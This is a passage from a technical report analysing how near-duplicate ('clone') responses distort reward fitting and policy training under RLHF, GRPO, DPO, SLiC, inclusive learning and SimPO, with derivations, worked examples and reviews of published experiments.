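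GRPO can amplify these small differences. Suppose all eight responses in a group are versions of one answer, four with a fitted reward of 1.00 and four with 1.02. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these rewards into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if four responses had failed a checker and four had passed. A checker would have given all eight the same reward, and the update would have been zero. GRPO with a checker therefore stops shifting probability among near-clones once every sample is correct, but with a preference-fitted reward it can continue at full strength because of differences that may be mostly noise (own derivation).

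Dierking and colleagues studied shifts between groups by training models on multiple-choice questions about cultural values. Each question had two defensible answers, and they labelled one side as preferred. In their RLHF runs, they calculated the expected reward and the KL penalty exactly from the answer options, so chance differences between samples could not have caused a collapse. The preferred side still became dominant, including on topics held out of training. The e^{Δ/β} bound predicts this behaviour for groups with different rewards. The experiment doesn't test how probability is divided among clones with nearly equal rewards.

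### Setting the shares directly

Some proposed remedies for collapse create a new sensitivity to clones. Lochab and colleagues add a term that pushes the policy towards a uniform distribution over correct answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of problems solved in at least one of 64 attempts from 68.4% to 73.2%, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. Their theory treats each solution strategy as one item, but the training weights use the probabilities of individual sampled responses. If every wording counts separately, a strategy with ten wordings gets ten times the share of a strategy with one. The correction by Sinha and colleagues also favors clones, because it aims for probabilities proportional to reward. Splitting one outcome into two with the same reward therefore doubles their combined odds against all the others (own derivation). Under the ordinary KL-regularized optimum,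 copies that split their original's reference probability and keep its reward have the same total probability as the original did.

Dierking and colleagues instead divide the possible responses into perspectives, choose how often each should appear, and add a second KL penalty for departing from those frequencies. They prove that the best policy keeps the proportions within each perspective that RLHF would produce and changes only each perspective's total probability. The totals become a weighted geometric average of the RLHF totals and the target. If each clone class counts as a perspective and the two penalties have equal weight, the clone of c divides the odds of a against b by three instead of nine (own arithmetic). Enforcing the target exactly would remove the clone's effect on class totals, but also the effect of the annotators' preferences. Developers would also need a way to decide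 which responses belong to the same class. Dierking and colleagues use a language model to classify responses by perspective, and have so far tested the method only in two preliminary settings.

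## Proofs about DPO: where it matches two-stage training and where it does not

DPO trains a policy without a separate reward model, using a loss derived from the formula for the optimal policy. Under ideal conditions, it therefore reaches the same policy as two-stage training (reward fitting followed by policy optimization), including any distortion that clones cause. Real training departs from these conditions in several ways, some of which matter most when the data contain near-duplicates.

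### From the optimal policy to the DPO loss

The optimal policy for a reward r is $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Z is a sum over every response the model could produce, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both responses:

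$$r(x) - r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Putting this difference into the logistic loss, with the policy in training in place of π\*, gives the DPO loss.

A policy π implies the reward $r_\pi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$, and the DPO loss of π is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss of r_π. Rewards that differ by a constant predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of such rewards has one member of the form r_π, the one for which Z = 1. Searching over policies is therefore the same as searching over reward gaps. If r̂ minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, its optimal policy minimizes the DPO loss, and no other policy does, because r̂ is unique up to a constant.

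The argument requires that the policy can adjust each response's probability separately and that the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability. The comparisons must connect all the responses, directly or through other responses, and the best fit must be finite. Both methods must use the same comparisons, with no penalty on large rewards.

### The same clone effects

When these conditions hold, every result about clones in the unpenalized fit also holds for DPO. In the three-type population, one clone of c puts b ahead of a under DPO, with the same policy probabilities as before. The implied reward gaps are the same for every β, so changing β doesn't prevent the flip.

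*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) derives the minimizer of the DPO loss without assuming a Bradley–Terry model, and concludes that DPO and RLHF can produce very different policies because DPO's result depends on the data distribution. But RLHF's fitted reward depends on that distribution in the same way, so the two methods produce the same policy when they use the same comparisons and the policy's probabilities are unrestricted. The policies can differ only if the methods use different data, developers obtained the reward in some other way, or one of the conditions for equivalence fails.

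Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, simulated both methods on a population in which 60% of people want one kind of message, 40% want another, and nobody cares about the wording. The more popular kind had 10 wordings and the other had 100. When people chose between two messages, both methods learned to produce the more popular kind consistently as the data grew. With larger choice sets, both learned to produce the other kind. The theory predicts the result for pairs, because messages of the same kind are exact clones, so the pool has only two distinct responses.

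The two methods can give different results for neural networks, which don't have a free parameter for each response. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B both as a reward model and with DPO. They used the HH-RLHF prompts and responses, but relabelled the pairs using three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and mid-length text. On test pairs, the reward model's order agreed with the average reward of the three types 89.6% of the time, while the order implied by the DPO policy agreed 67.4% of the time. If the equivalence held for trained networks, these figures would be the same. Length may be an unusually bad case for DPO, since it is presumably easier for a reward model to detect in the text than for a policy to express through token probabilities. Still, the 22-point difference is a good reason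 not to assume that a clone effect measured in a reward model will have the same size in a DPO policy.

### Responses that nobody compared

Annotators compare only a tiny share of the responses a language model can produce, and the DPO loss depends only on the probability ratios between compared responses. Suppose a beats b in 75% of comparisons, a′ is an exact clone of a that nobody compared, the reference policy gives each of the three a probability of 1/3, and β = 1. Any policy that makes a three times as likely as b then minimizes the loss, including all of those below (own arithmetic).

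| Policy | a | b | a′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone disappears | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Clone gets most of the probability | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Clone gets nearly everything | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.996 |
| Clone has the same reward as a | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

Only the last row treats the two copies alike, and nothing in the loss favours it.

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, note that DPO has one constraint for two unknowns, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. In their example the reference probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, and the best fit makes the preferred response 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, and so do 0.001 and 0.00005 (the second pair is this report's calculation). The same fit can therefore make both responses more likely or reduce both probabilities to nearly zero. *Preference learning made easy*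 (2025) constructs a policy that ranks two responses correctly but puts most of its probability on a third, which people like much less and which the reference policy never produces. This policy has a lower DPO loss than the reference. The KL penalty in two-stage training would rule it out because its divergence from the reference is infinite.

With free parameters, neither DPO nor the Bradley–Terry loss in two-stage training determines the reward of an uncompared clone a′. In practice, though, a trained reward model computes a score for a′ from its text. That score will probably be close to the score of a, and the policy step then keeps the ratio of their probabilities near its value under the reference policy. DPO never evaluates a′. The probability of a′ changes only as a side effect of updates to a and b, because the responses share parameters and all the probabilities have to sum to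 one.

There is some evidence that probability leaves the compared responses during DPO training. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the total probability of the preferred and rejected responses gradually declined, which it interprets as a shift towards responses outside the data, including irrelevant ones. But this total covers only two exact texts, so it would also fall if the model moved from the preferred response to paraphrases of it, which would be harmless. Distinguishing this from a shift to irrelevant responses would require adding up the probability of all the responses in each clone class.

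Some of the proposed fixes determine the missing mass without treating clones alike. Asadi and colleagues constrain the pair, for instance by keeping the sum of the two log-probabilities at its reference value. They prove that the preferred response then becomes more likely than under the reference policy and the rejected one less likely. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) traces the problem to an oversimplified regularizer in DPO and restores the full version, under which all uncompared and tied responses have the same fixed ratio to their reference probability. If the policy could set each response's probability freely, an uncompared clone of a winning answer would get the same ratio as any other uncompared text, while the original would gain probability (own derivation). The clone would share in the gain only because the network tends to treat similar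 texts alike.

### A clone compared only with its original

Comparing a clone once can be worse than not comparing it at all. Suppose one annotator compares c with its exact clone c′, and c′ appears nowhere else in the data. The annotator has to pick one, so the choice is random. The reward of c′ then appears in only one term of the loss, and nothing limits the gap between the two copies' rewards.

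If c′ loses, its implied reward falls without limit and its probability goes to zero. If the copies had shared c's reference probability equally, the class keeps only half of its odds against all other responses. If c′ wins, its implied reward rises without limit and the policy puts all its probability on c′, even if annotators prefer several other responses to c by a wide margin, because c′ was never compared with them. Any response with a single comparison would go to one of these extremes, but the label between clones is pure noise, so chance decides whether the model always produces c′ or never does (own derivation). No value of β prevents this, and unpenalized two-stage training fails in the same way.

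If c′ also faces other responses and wins some of those comparisons and loses others, the optimum is usually finite, and the remaining error is ordinary sampling noise. Real training also stops long before any limit, and how far it gets depends partly on the size of the updates. In the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive, the weight on each pair is $\sigma(r_\pi(l) - r_\pi(w))$, where w is the winner and l the loser. It starts at 1/2 for every pair, so a near-tie gets the same initial weight as an obvious preference. At β = 0.1, the weight has only fallen to 0.45 when the ratio between two copies has shifted by a factor of seven (own arithmetic).

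Asadi and colleagues note that soft labels, which treat the winner as preferred with probability 1 − ε instead of 1, keep the optimum finite. But the usual softening is far too weak for clones. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the optimal ratio between two copies' probabilities is still about 3.5 billion times their reference ratio. To limit that factor to two, the label would have to be 51.7% (own arithmetic). Recording the comparison as a tie would leave the copies at their reference ratio. Dropping it would leave c′ uncompared and its probability undetermined.

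Training on near-identical preferred and rejected texts can also make both less likely, a separate problem that comes from gradients and shared parameters. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) illustrates this drop in both probabilities for preference pairs in general. In experiments with one-word answers, *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that the preferred word's probability fell in every run. When the two words were similar in meaning, the probability often moved to words with the opposite meaning.

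### How the sampling distribution sets the order

Shirali and colleagues prove the DPO version of the Borda result. They divide annotators into types, each with its own reward, and assume that developers draw both responses in a pair independently from the comparison distribution. With unlimited data, DPO raises the probability of responses with higher Borda scores more, relative to the reference policy. The proof is the same as for fitted rewards, with r_π in place of r. They also trained DPO policies in a small simulated environment with 40 possible responses, and the results largely followed the Borda order.

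They are concerned that the policy then depends on how developers collected the data, while the policy that is best for the average reward does not. In one example, half the annotators have rewards of 6, 1 and 4 for the responses y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the other half have rewards of 3, 9 and 4. With y₁ and y₂ equally common, raising y₃'s share of the comparison distribution from 2% to 4% moves y₁ ahead of y₂. Adding one exact clone of a rare response can have this effect. The change is small, because annotators choose y₂ over y₁ only 50.2% of the time. At β = 0.1 with a uniform reference policy, the odds of y₁ against y₂ go from 0.96 to 1.01 (own arithmetic).

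Another of their examples changes the policy more. They keep the rewards for y₁ and y₂, leave out y₃, and add a response that everyone gives a reward of 2. With uniform sampling, y₁ overtakes y₂, and its odds against y₂ at β = 0.1 rise from 0.92 to about 24 (own arithmetic). However, the new response is not a clone, and adding exact clones of y₁ or y₂ would have changed nothing.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often sampling matters for real opinions by estimating rewards from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, treating the answer options as responses. Changing the sampling distribution could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top option in 136. In half the cases, moving less than 23% of the probability between options was enough. Adding two exact clones of one option to a pool of five moves about that much (own arithmetic), but only towards the cloned option,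 which may not change the ranking. Survey options are also much more distinct than a chatbot's answers to one prompt. The 20% is therefore best read as evidence that such preferences occur outside constructed examples, not as an estimate of how often they occur in preference datasets.

### When pairs are not independent

The Borda result depends on independent draws. Let W(x, y) be the share of all comparisons that are between x and y, in either order. Setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero gives, for every x,

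$$\sum_y W(x,y)\,\big[\sigma(r_\pi(x) - r_\pi(y)) - P(x \succ y)\big] = 0.$$

When the two responses in a pair are drawn independently, W(x, y) is proportional to D(x)D(y), so D(x) cancels and leaves the win-rate equation. Otherwise, each response has its own mix of opponents, so no single increasing function connects average win rates to rewards, and the proof of the Borda order no longer holds.

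The three-type population shows how much the choice of pairs can matter. Because its majority preferences form a cycle, developers can put any of the three responses first by leaving out one pair (own arithmetic):

| Pairs compared | Order of implied rewards | Gap between first and second | Gap between second and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| a with b, b with c | a, b, c | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| b with c, c with a | b, c, a | 0.57 | 0.20 |
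| c with a, a with b | c, a, b | 0.20 | 0.57 |

Each fit matches the win rates of its two pairs exactly, so the problem does not show up in the training loss. If the data came from a single Bradley–Terry model, the problem would not arise here either, whatever the pair weights.

Pair weights also help in judging simple remedies for clones, such as filtering out comparisons between near-duplicates. Filtering avoids the noisy labels that push two copies' rewards apart, but clones can still change how the other responses rank. If two exact clones face the same opponents equally often, they have equal rewards, so the comparison between them contributes zero to the sum and removing it changes nothing. One clone of c still puts b ahead of a. For exact clones, as with independent draws, dividing the weight of each pair (x, c) among the copies of c works if the proportions are the same for every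 opponent x (own derivation).

A loss function proposed by Shirali and colleagues avoids the problem differently. An annotator of each type labels every pair, and developers train only on the pairs where all annotators agree. If each type follows a Bradley–Terry model, the unanimous labels do too, with reward gaps equal to the types' average gap times the number of types. Exact clones therefore can't change the fitted gaps, whatever the pair weights (own derivation). In the Llama-3-8B experiment, this method raised the DPO policy's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%.

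This approach discards a huge amount of data when people disagree strongly. A panel of ten that matched the three-type population would be unanimous on a and b about once in 1.8 million comparisons (own arithmetic). Shirali and colleagues prove that direct methods of this kind cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types, any loss function that reliably finds the best policy for the average reward has to ignore the pairs on which the types disagree.

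### Drawing new comparisons from the policy

In iterated DPO, developers train a policy, sample new responses from it, collect fresh comparisons and train again. This is a form of on-policy training, in which the comparisons come from the model being trained instead of a fixed dataset. Suppose the first round is the three-type population with one clone of c, at β = 0.1 and with the copies sharing c's reference probability. The resulting policy gives a 0.25, b 0.68 and c's class 0.07, and independent draws from it give these average Borda scores:

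- a: 0.25 × 0.500 + 0.68 × 0.639 + 0.07 × 0.451 ≈ 0.59
- b: 0.25 × 0.361 + 0.68 × 0.500 + 0.07 × 0.639 ≈ 0.47
- c: 0.25 × 0.549 + 0.68 × 0.361 + 0.07 × 0.500 ≈ 0.42

Response a leads again, with a fitted reward 0.48 above b's. If developers make the first policy the new reference and keep β at 0.1, the next policy produces response a 98% of the time (own arithmetic).

New sampling removes one source of distortion. In the original dataset, c and its clone made up half of all draws because c was listed twice. Now they make up 7% together, and adding more wordings of c wouldn't change that as long as they split the same total probability. But if the reference policy gives an answer extra probability because it has many wordings, that answer will also appear more often in the new comparisons.

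Response a recovered because b had become the most common opponent and a beats b, not because the new round corrected the earlier mistake. In a third round, with a at 98%, c would come first with a Borda score of 0.55 to a's 0.50, because c beats a (own arithmetic). Each round favours whichever response does well against the currently dominant one, so the leading response can keep changing when the population's preferences are cyclic.

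On-policy training has a better chance when there is a majority favourite, meaning a response that beats every other head to head. Once the policy produces the favourite nearly all the time, the favourite's Borda score is close to 1/2 and every other score is below 1/2, so it keeps the highest score. No other response can stay on top this way, because the favourite would score higher against it (own derivation). A clone that displaced the favourite in a fixed dataset would therefore not displace it permanently. This doesn't prove that repeated training reaches the favourite, since a third response may do even better than the favourite against the current leader.

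On-policy sampling also produces more comparisons between versions of the same answer. With probabilities of 0.25, 0.68 and 0.07 for a, b and c, 53% of pairs of independent samples contain two versions of the same answer. When a reaches 98%, more than 95% do (own arithmetic). Most labels would then record choices between near-duplicates. Many of these pairs would be compared only once, and hard labels on such pairs push the copies apart at random.

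## Theory and simulation for choices among several responses and for other training losses

Annotators sometimes choose among more than two responses. For example, a tool that drafts replies for a customer-service agent may show four, and the agent's pick can be used as training feedback. Xu and colleagues studied how equivalent responses affect this kind of data and two training methods that use a response's own probability as its reward. In both settings, copies can reverse the order of two answers even when the pool contains only two distinct ones. Pairwise reward fitting avoids this reversal in the two-answer case.

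### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The usual way to extend the Bradley–Terry model to a set Y of several responses is the logit model:

$$P(x \mid Y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{\sum_{y \in Y} e^{r(y)}}.$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. With more, the ratio of the probabilities of choosing x and y is still $e^{r(x)-r(y)}$, whatever else is in the set. This property is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) in R. Duncan Luce's 1959 sense.

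Xu and colleagues show why the logit model fails for text, using "dog", "cat" and "feline" as guesses at someone's favourite pet. Suppose people are as likely to prefer dogs as cats, so all three guesses have equal rewards. Half of them choose "dog" over "cat". If "feline" is added as a third option, the logit model predicts that only a third will choose "dog". But a synonym for "cat" gives dog lovers no reason to change their minds, so a more sensible prediction is that half will still choose "dog", a quarter "cat" and a quarter "feline".

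The logit model goes wrong because it treats a person's tastes for different responses as independent. It is equivalent to adding a random bonus to each response's reward, drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution for each person and response, and having each person pick the response with the highest total. But the bonuses for "cat" and "feline" should be nearly identical, because anyone who likes one likes the other.

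In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Bradley–Terry training violates a different IIA principle, which concerns the ranking that a method produces from everyone's preferences. The problem here is that the model assumes IIA for individual choices, but people's choices violate it.

### Two wordings split the majority's choices

Xu and colleagues simulated a population in which 60% of people prefer concise explanations and 40% prefer verbose ones. When shown several explanations, each person picks at random among those of the kind they prefer.

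Suppose every annotator sees the same two concise messages and one verbose message. Annotators choose each concise message 30% of the time and the verbose one 40% of the time. The logit model fits these figures exactly when the verbose message's reward is ln(4/3), or 0.29, higher than that of either concise one. At β = 0.1, this difference multiplies the odds of the verbose message against either concise message by about 18 (own arithmetic). If annotators had seen only one concise message and the verbose one, they would have chosen the concise one 60% of the time, and its reward would have been 0.41 higher than the verbose one's.

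This is vote splitting, as under plurality voting. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from Oregon's 1934 election for governor. A Democrat won with 116,677 votes against 95,519 for a Republican running as an independent and 86,923 for the official Republican candidate. Together, the two Republicans had 61% of the three candidates' votes (own arithmetic).

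With n copies of a response that a share p of people prefer, and one copy of its rival, the rival's fitted lead is

$$\log \frac{n(1-p)}{p},$$

which grows without limit as n increases (own derivation). Two copies are enough to defeat a 60% majority, and ten are enough to defeat a 90% majority.

This happens only if the copies are about equally popular. If more than two thirds of the concise group choose the same concise message, that message gets more than 40% of all choices and stays ahead (own arithmetic). A ranked clone that always loses to its original takes no choices away from it.

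### When the majority's response loses

Annotators usually see random sets, so the number of concise messages varies from one set to the next. Let K be the number of messages in each set, ζ the probability that a sampled message is concise, and p the share of people who prefer concise messages. Xu and colleagues prove that for K of at least 3, two-stage training and DPO both end up producing only verbose messages, as the data grow, if

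$$p < F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1 - \zeta^K - (1-\zeta)^K}.$$

F is the average share of concise messages in sets that contain both kinds. (Sets with only one kind carry no information about which kind people prefer.) The proof compares F with p, the probability that people choose a concise message from a mixed set. If the two kinds had equal rewards, this probability would be F under the logit model. When p is lower than F, the fit has to give concise messages a lower reward than the other kind.

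For pairs, F is 1/2 whatever ζ is, because every mixed pair has one message of each kind. The response that the majority prefers therefore always gets the higher reward. For sets of three, F is (1 + ζ)/3. In very large sets, F approaches ζ, so a kind of response gets the lower reward whenever people choose it less often than the sampler produces it. But F cannot exceed (K − 1)/K, since a mixed set contains at least one verbose message. In sets of four, the response preferred by a majority of 75% or more therefore still gets the higher reward (own derivation).

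The table uses p = 0.6 and ζ = 0.8 from Xu and colleagues' simulations. The last two columns (own arithmetic) give the fitted reward gap with unlimited data and the policy's total probability of a concise message at β = 0.1, when the reference policy produces concise messages 80% of the time.

| Messages per set | F | Lead of concise over verbose | Probability of a concise message |
|---|---|---|---|
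| 2 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 99.6% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.66 | −0.30 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.70 | −0.50 | 3% |
| limit | 0.80 | −0.98 | 0.02% |

In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the base policy generated the sets from 10 concise and 100 verbose messages, with messages of the same kind equally likely. They averaged the results over 100 runs. Both methods favoured concise messages when the sets were pairs but verbose ones when the sets were larger, even though the base policy already favoured concise messages.

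For sets of three, F is exactly 0.6, the same as the simulated majority, so the proposition does not apply because it requires p to be strictly below F. With unlimited data, the two kinds get equal rewards. In any finite dataset, chance puts one kind slightly ahead, so about half of the runs should end up with each kind (own derivation). The theory therefore predicts a consistent collapse to verbose messages only for sets of four or more.

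The collapse is complete partly because Xu and colleagues multiply the expected reward, but not the KL penalty, by the number of data points. In the notation used so far, this means β shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, so a response that keeps even a small reward lead eventually gets all the probability. At a fixed β, the policy would settle at values like those in the table.

The 10-to-100 imbalance in wordings does not affect this result, because F depends only on how often each kind of message appears in the sets. The reward for concise messages falls because they make up 80% of the responses being compared, however many wordings they are split among. If developers kept drawing new sets of four from the latest policy, the order of the two rewards would flip each time the policy's share of concise messages crossed about 68%, so training would keep pulling the policy back from the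 majority's preference (own derivation).

Xu and colleagues use a simple model, with one reward parameter for each kind of message and perfect indifference between messages of the same kind. The vote splitting doesn't depend on these simplifications, and they found similar misranking in an experiment with the language model PaLM 2.

### Other ways to use a set of responses

Xu and colleagues suggest turning each multi-option choice into several pairwise ones, but warn that this may have its own flaws. The obvious conversion, which records the chosen message as beating every other message in the set, doesn't help. In the three-message example, each concise message beats the verbose one in 30% of sets and loses to it in 40%, so the fit still puts the verbose message ahead by ln(4/3). For random sets, the verbose kind ranks ahead exactly when p is below F, the same condition as before (own derivation).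 The problem remains because when someone picks one concise message, the data don't record that they would also have preferred the other one to the verbose message.

Full rankings contain that information. If annotators rank all the messages and developers break each ranking into pairs, a concise message beats a verbose one 60% of the time, and the fit is correct for any number of copies. But some methods treat a ranking as a series of logit choices, first of the best message overall, then of the best remaining one, and so on. Copies then help their own class, because everyone who prefers that class ranks every copy above the rival, and each copy counts as another win. With two concise messages and one verbose one, the estimated concise lead is 0.69 instead of the correct 0.41. If only 40% of people preferred concise messages, having four concise messages would still put them ahead (own derivation).

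Asking for the worst message has a similar effect. Berker and colleagues note that clones can help a candidate under the veto rule, which elects whoever the fewest voters rank last, because the clones split the last-place votes. In the three-message example, the 60% who like concise messages all name the verbose one as worst, while the other 40% split evenly between the two concise ones. A logit model of these choices scores each concise message ln 3, or 1.10, above the verbose one. If only 40% liked concise messages, each would still score 0.29 higher than the verbose one (own arithmetic).

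### Inclusive learning

Ordinary preference training with a small β tends towards whatever response is most popular. Inclusive learning aims to produce each response as often as people prefer it, so that a 60–40 split in the population becomes a 60–40 split in the output. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, propose doing this by using a response's log-probability as its reward. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

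$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi(x) + \pi(y)},$$

and fitting this formula to people's choices trains the policy directly.

One test of inclusive learning used a policy with only two possible outputs. Before training, the policy produced the less popular output 23% of the time, while a third of the population preferred it. Inclusive learning raised its share to one third, matching the population. With reinforcement learning, a weak KL penalty let the output almost disappear, and a strong one kept it near 23%. Each output had just one wording, so the test couldn't reveal a problem with clones.

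*RLHF and IIA* shows what goes wrong when outputs have several wordings. Suppose there are 10 concise messages and n verbose ones, and annotators compare one of each. People choose the concise message 60% of the time, so the fit makes each concise message 1.5 times as likely as each verbose one. Adding up the messages of each kind gives the total probability of a concise message:

$$\pi(\text{concise}) = \frac{10 \times 1.5}{10 \times 1.5 + n} = \frac{15}{15 + n}.$$

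With n = 10, this is 60%, as intended. With n = 100, it is 13%, even though people's choices between any two messages have not changed. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of concise messages and a large enough dataset, the total probability of the concise messages goes to zero as the number of verbose messages grows. Unlike the failure of two-stage training, this happens for choice sets of any size, including pairs. Their simulations showed the same decline.

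When a reward is fit on choices among several responses, copies can also have the opposite effect, lowering a response's reward by splitting its share of the choices. In inclusive learning on pairs, every copy gets the full probability that the original would have had relative to its rivals, so the class gains. The two effects can cancel. If every annotator sees two concise messages and one verbose one, and the policy can produce only these three, inclusive learning gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the concise messages get the correct total of 60% (own arithmetic). The effects cancel only if the sets contain wordings in roughly the same proportions as the policy's full range of outputs. In the simulated sampling, where 10 concise wordings made up 80% of the messages shown, going from pairs to sets of four would lower the concise share from 13% to 7% (own arithmetic).

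Xu and colleagues expect inclusive learning to favour long answers in real language models. An idea that takes a thousand words to express has far more equivalent wordings than one that takes ten, so a language model could express the longer idea nearly all the time even if 60% of people prefer the shorter one. This prediction depends on how the network generalizes. Their model gives every message of a kind the same probability, so when training changes the probability of the wordings that people compared, it changes the probability of the other wordings equally. A real network does this only to the extent that it treats the wordings alike.

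### SLiC

Sequence likelihood calibration, or SLiC, also compares responses by their own log-probabilities. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied it to human preferences with the loss

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(w) + \log \pi(l)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where w is the preferred response, l is the rejected one and y_ref is a target text that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. The loss stops pushing once the preferred response is $e^{\delta}$ times as likely as the other. Xu and colleagues analyse a version with a KL penalty in place of the last term, which Zhao and colleagues report performs about as well.

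They prove the same result for SLiC with pairs as for inclusive learning: the preferred kind's probability goes to zero as the number of wordings of the other kind grows. Their printed proof swaps the chosen and rejected responses in the loss, but the conclusion also holds for the loss above. If most people prefer concise messages and there is plenty of data, the average loss is lowest when each concise message is $e^{\delta}$ times as likely as each verbose one, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. With the margin that Zhao and colleagues used, δ = 1, and 10 concise messages, the concise share is 73% when there are 10 verbose messages and 21% when there are 100 (own derivation).

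SLiC also does not determine a unique split of probability between two exact clones. If people choose between them at random, the average loss is the same for every probability ratio from $e^{-\delta}$ to $e^{\delta}$ (own derivation). In this case, inclusive learning has a unique optimum at equal probabilities, and DPO has one at the reference policy's ratio.

Zhao and colleagues did see responses get longer when they trained models to summarize Reddit posts. When they applied the loss directly to human comparisons, summary length kept growing, and the checkpoint they selected averaged 41 words, compared with 24 before preference training. This fits the prediction about long answers but is weak evidence for it. With the same loss but pairs from the model's own samples, length leveled off at about 38 words, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the continued growth on human comparisons came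 from training on text written by other models. An ordinary RLHF model in their comparison also wrote longer summaries than its starting point, 33 words against 25, so annotators may have liked more detail.

### What dividing by the reference policy does

DPO's reward is $\beta \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}$, so it measures how much training has changed a response's probability, not how large that probability is. Suppose a share p of people prefer concise messages and the comparisons are pairs. At the optimum, the odds of a concise message are

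$$\frac{\pi(\text{concise})}{\pi(\text{verbose})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{concise})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{verbose})} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

DPO multiplies the reference probability of every verbose message by the same factor, so splitting a fixed total probability among more wordings doesn't change how often the trained policy is verbose. If the reference policy is concise 80% of the time, p = 0.6 and β = 1, the trained policy is concise 86% of the time with either 10 or 100 verbose wordings (own derivation).

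The protection depends on the reference policy. If the reference gives all 110 messages equal probability, the concise share falls to 13%, the same as under inclusive learning. Inclusive learning without its own KL penalty is DPO with β = 1 and a uniform reference, because dividing every probability by the same constant doesn't change any comparison (own derivation). A language model's reference policy isn't uniform over strings, but fine-tuning on many rewordings of one answer moves it closer to uniform.

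Later methods have dropped the reference policy again. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use a response's average log-probability per token as its reward, and require the preferred response to win by a margin. They report that this outperforms DPO on standard chat benchmarks and saves memory and computation. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show that apart from the averaging and the margin, SimPO corresponds to maximizing expected reward plus α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The best policy for that objective is

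$$\pi(x) = \frac{e^{r(x)/\alpha}}{\sum_y e^{r(y)/\alpha}}.$$

Every string has equal weight here, as under a uniform reference policy, so doubling the number of equally good wordings doubles the class's odds if rewards stay fixed.

SimPO's averaging over tokens works against this. If people like a 10-token message and a 1,000-token message equally, inclusive learning would give them the same probability. SimPO without its margin would give them the same average log-probability per token, so if the short message had a probability of $e^{-10}$, the long one would have $e^{-1000}$. The long answer may have many more wordings, but each is much less likely. In this example, the two effects balance only if the number of equivalent wordings grows by a factor of $e$ for every extra token, and there is no particular reason to expect exactly that rate (own derivation). For answers of equal length,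 averaging doesn't discount the one with more wordings.

Çağatan and Akgün also trained models with reinforcement learning and an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. They had to average the bonus over tokens too, because a model could otherwise increase it by writing longer responses. At 2.8 billion parameters, none of the entropy-regularized runs improved on the model they started from, and some did worse, while KL-regularized training remained stable. These results suggest that the reference policy does more than correct for the number of wordings, although the runs didn't test clones and each setting had only one seed.

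### The direction of the effect

The table shows how adding equally good copies of a response affects its class. The rows on worst choices, rankings and entropy are this report's own derivations.

| Training method | Annotators' task | Effect on the copied class | Copies that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage training or DPO | Pick the better of two | None with two distinct answers, either direction with more | Those shown to annotators |
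| Two-stage training or DPO | Pick the best of several | Hurts | Those shown to annotators |
| Reward fit | Pick the worst of several | Helps | Those shown to annotators |
| Reward fit | Rank several, treated as successive choices | Helps | Those shown to annotators |
| Inclusive learning or SLiC | Pick the better of two | Helps | All that the policy can produce |
| Entropy bonus, no reference policy | None, rewards fixed | Helps | All that the policy can produce |

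Two-stage training and DPO can fail even when annotators compare only pairs. In the three-type population from Procaccia and colleagues, adding a single clone changes the winner. Xu and colleagues say these methods fail only when annotators see more than two messages, which is true of their population because it has just two distinct answers. Picking the best of several responses still differs from choosing between pairs, because copies then split a response's support even against rivals it beats head to head.

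## Experiments that added near-duplicates to training data

Three experiments trained neural networks on preference data with and without near-duplicates of an answer. In all three, the ranking changed as the theory predicts, but the annotators were simulated, with preferences the researchers had chosen. The language models date from 2022 to 2024, so their accuracy figures are out of date, but developers still use the same loss functions.

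### A second food topic in descriptions of Paris

Procaccia and colleagues trained reward models on answers to a single request, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the descriptions and simulated the annotators. For each comparison, the researchers drew two topics at random from food, art and romance, and had the model write a new description on each. They then drew one of three annotator types and told the model to choose as that type would. One type, for example, might really like food, be mildly interested in romance and be very uninterested in art.

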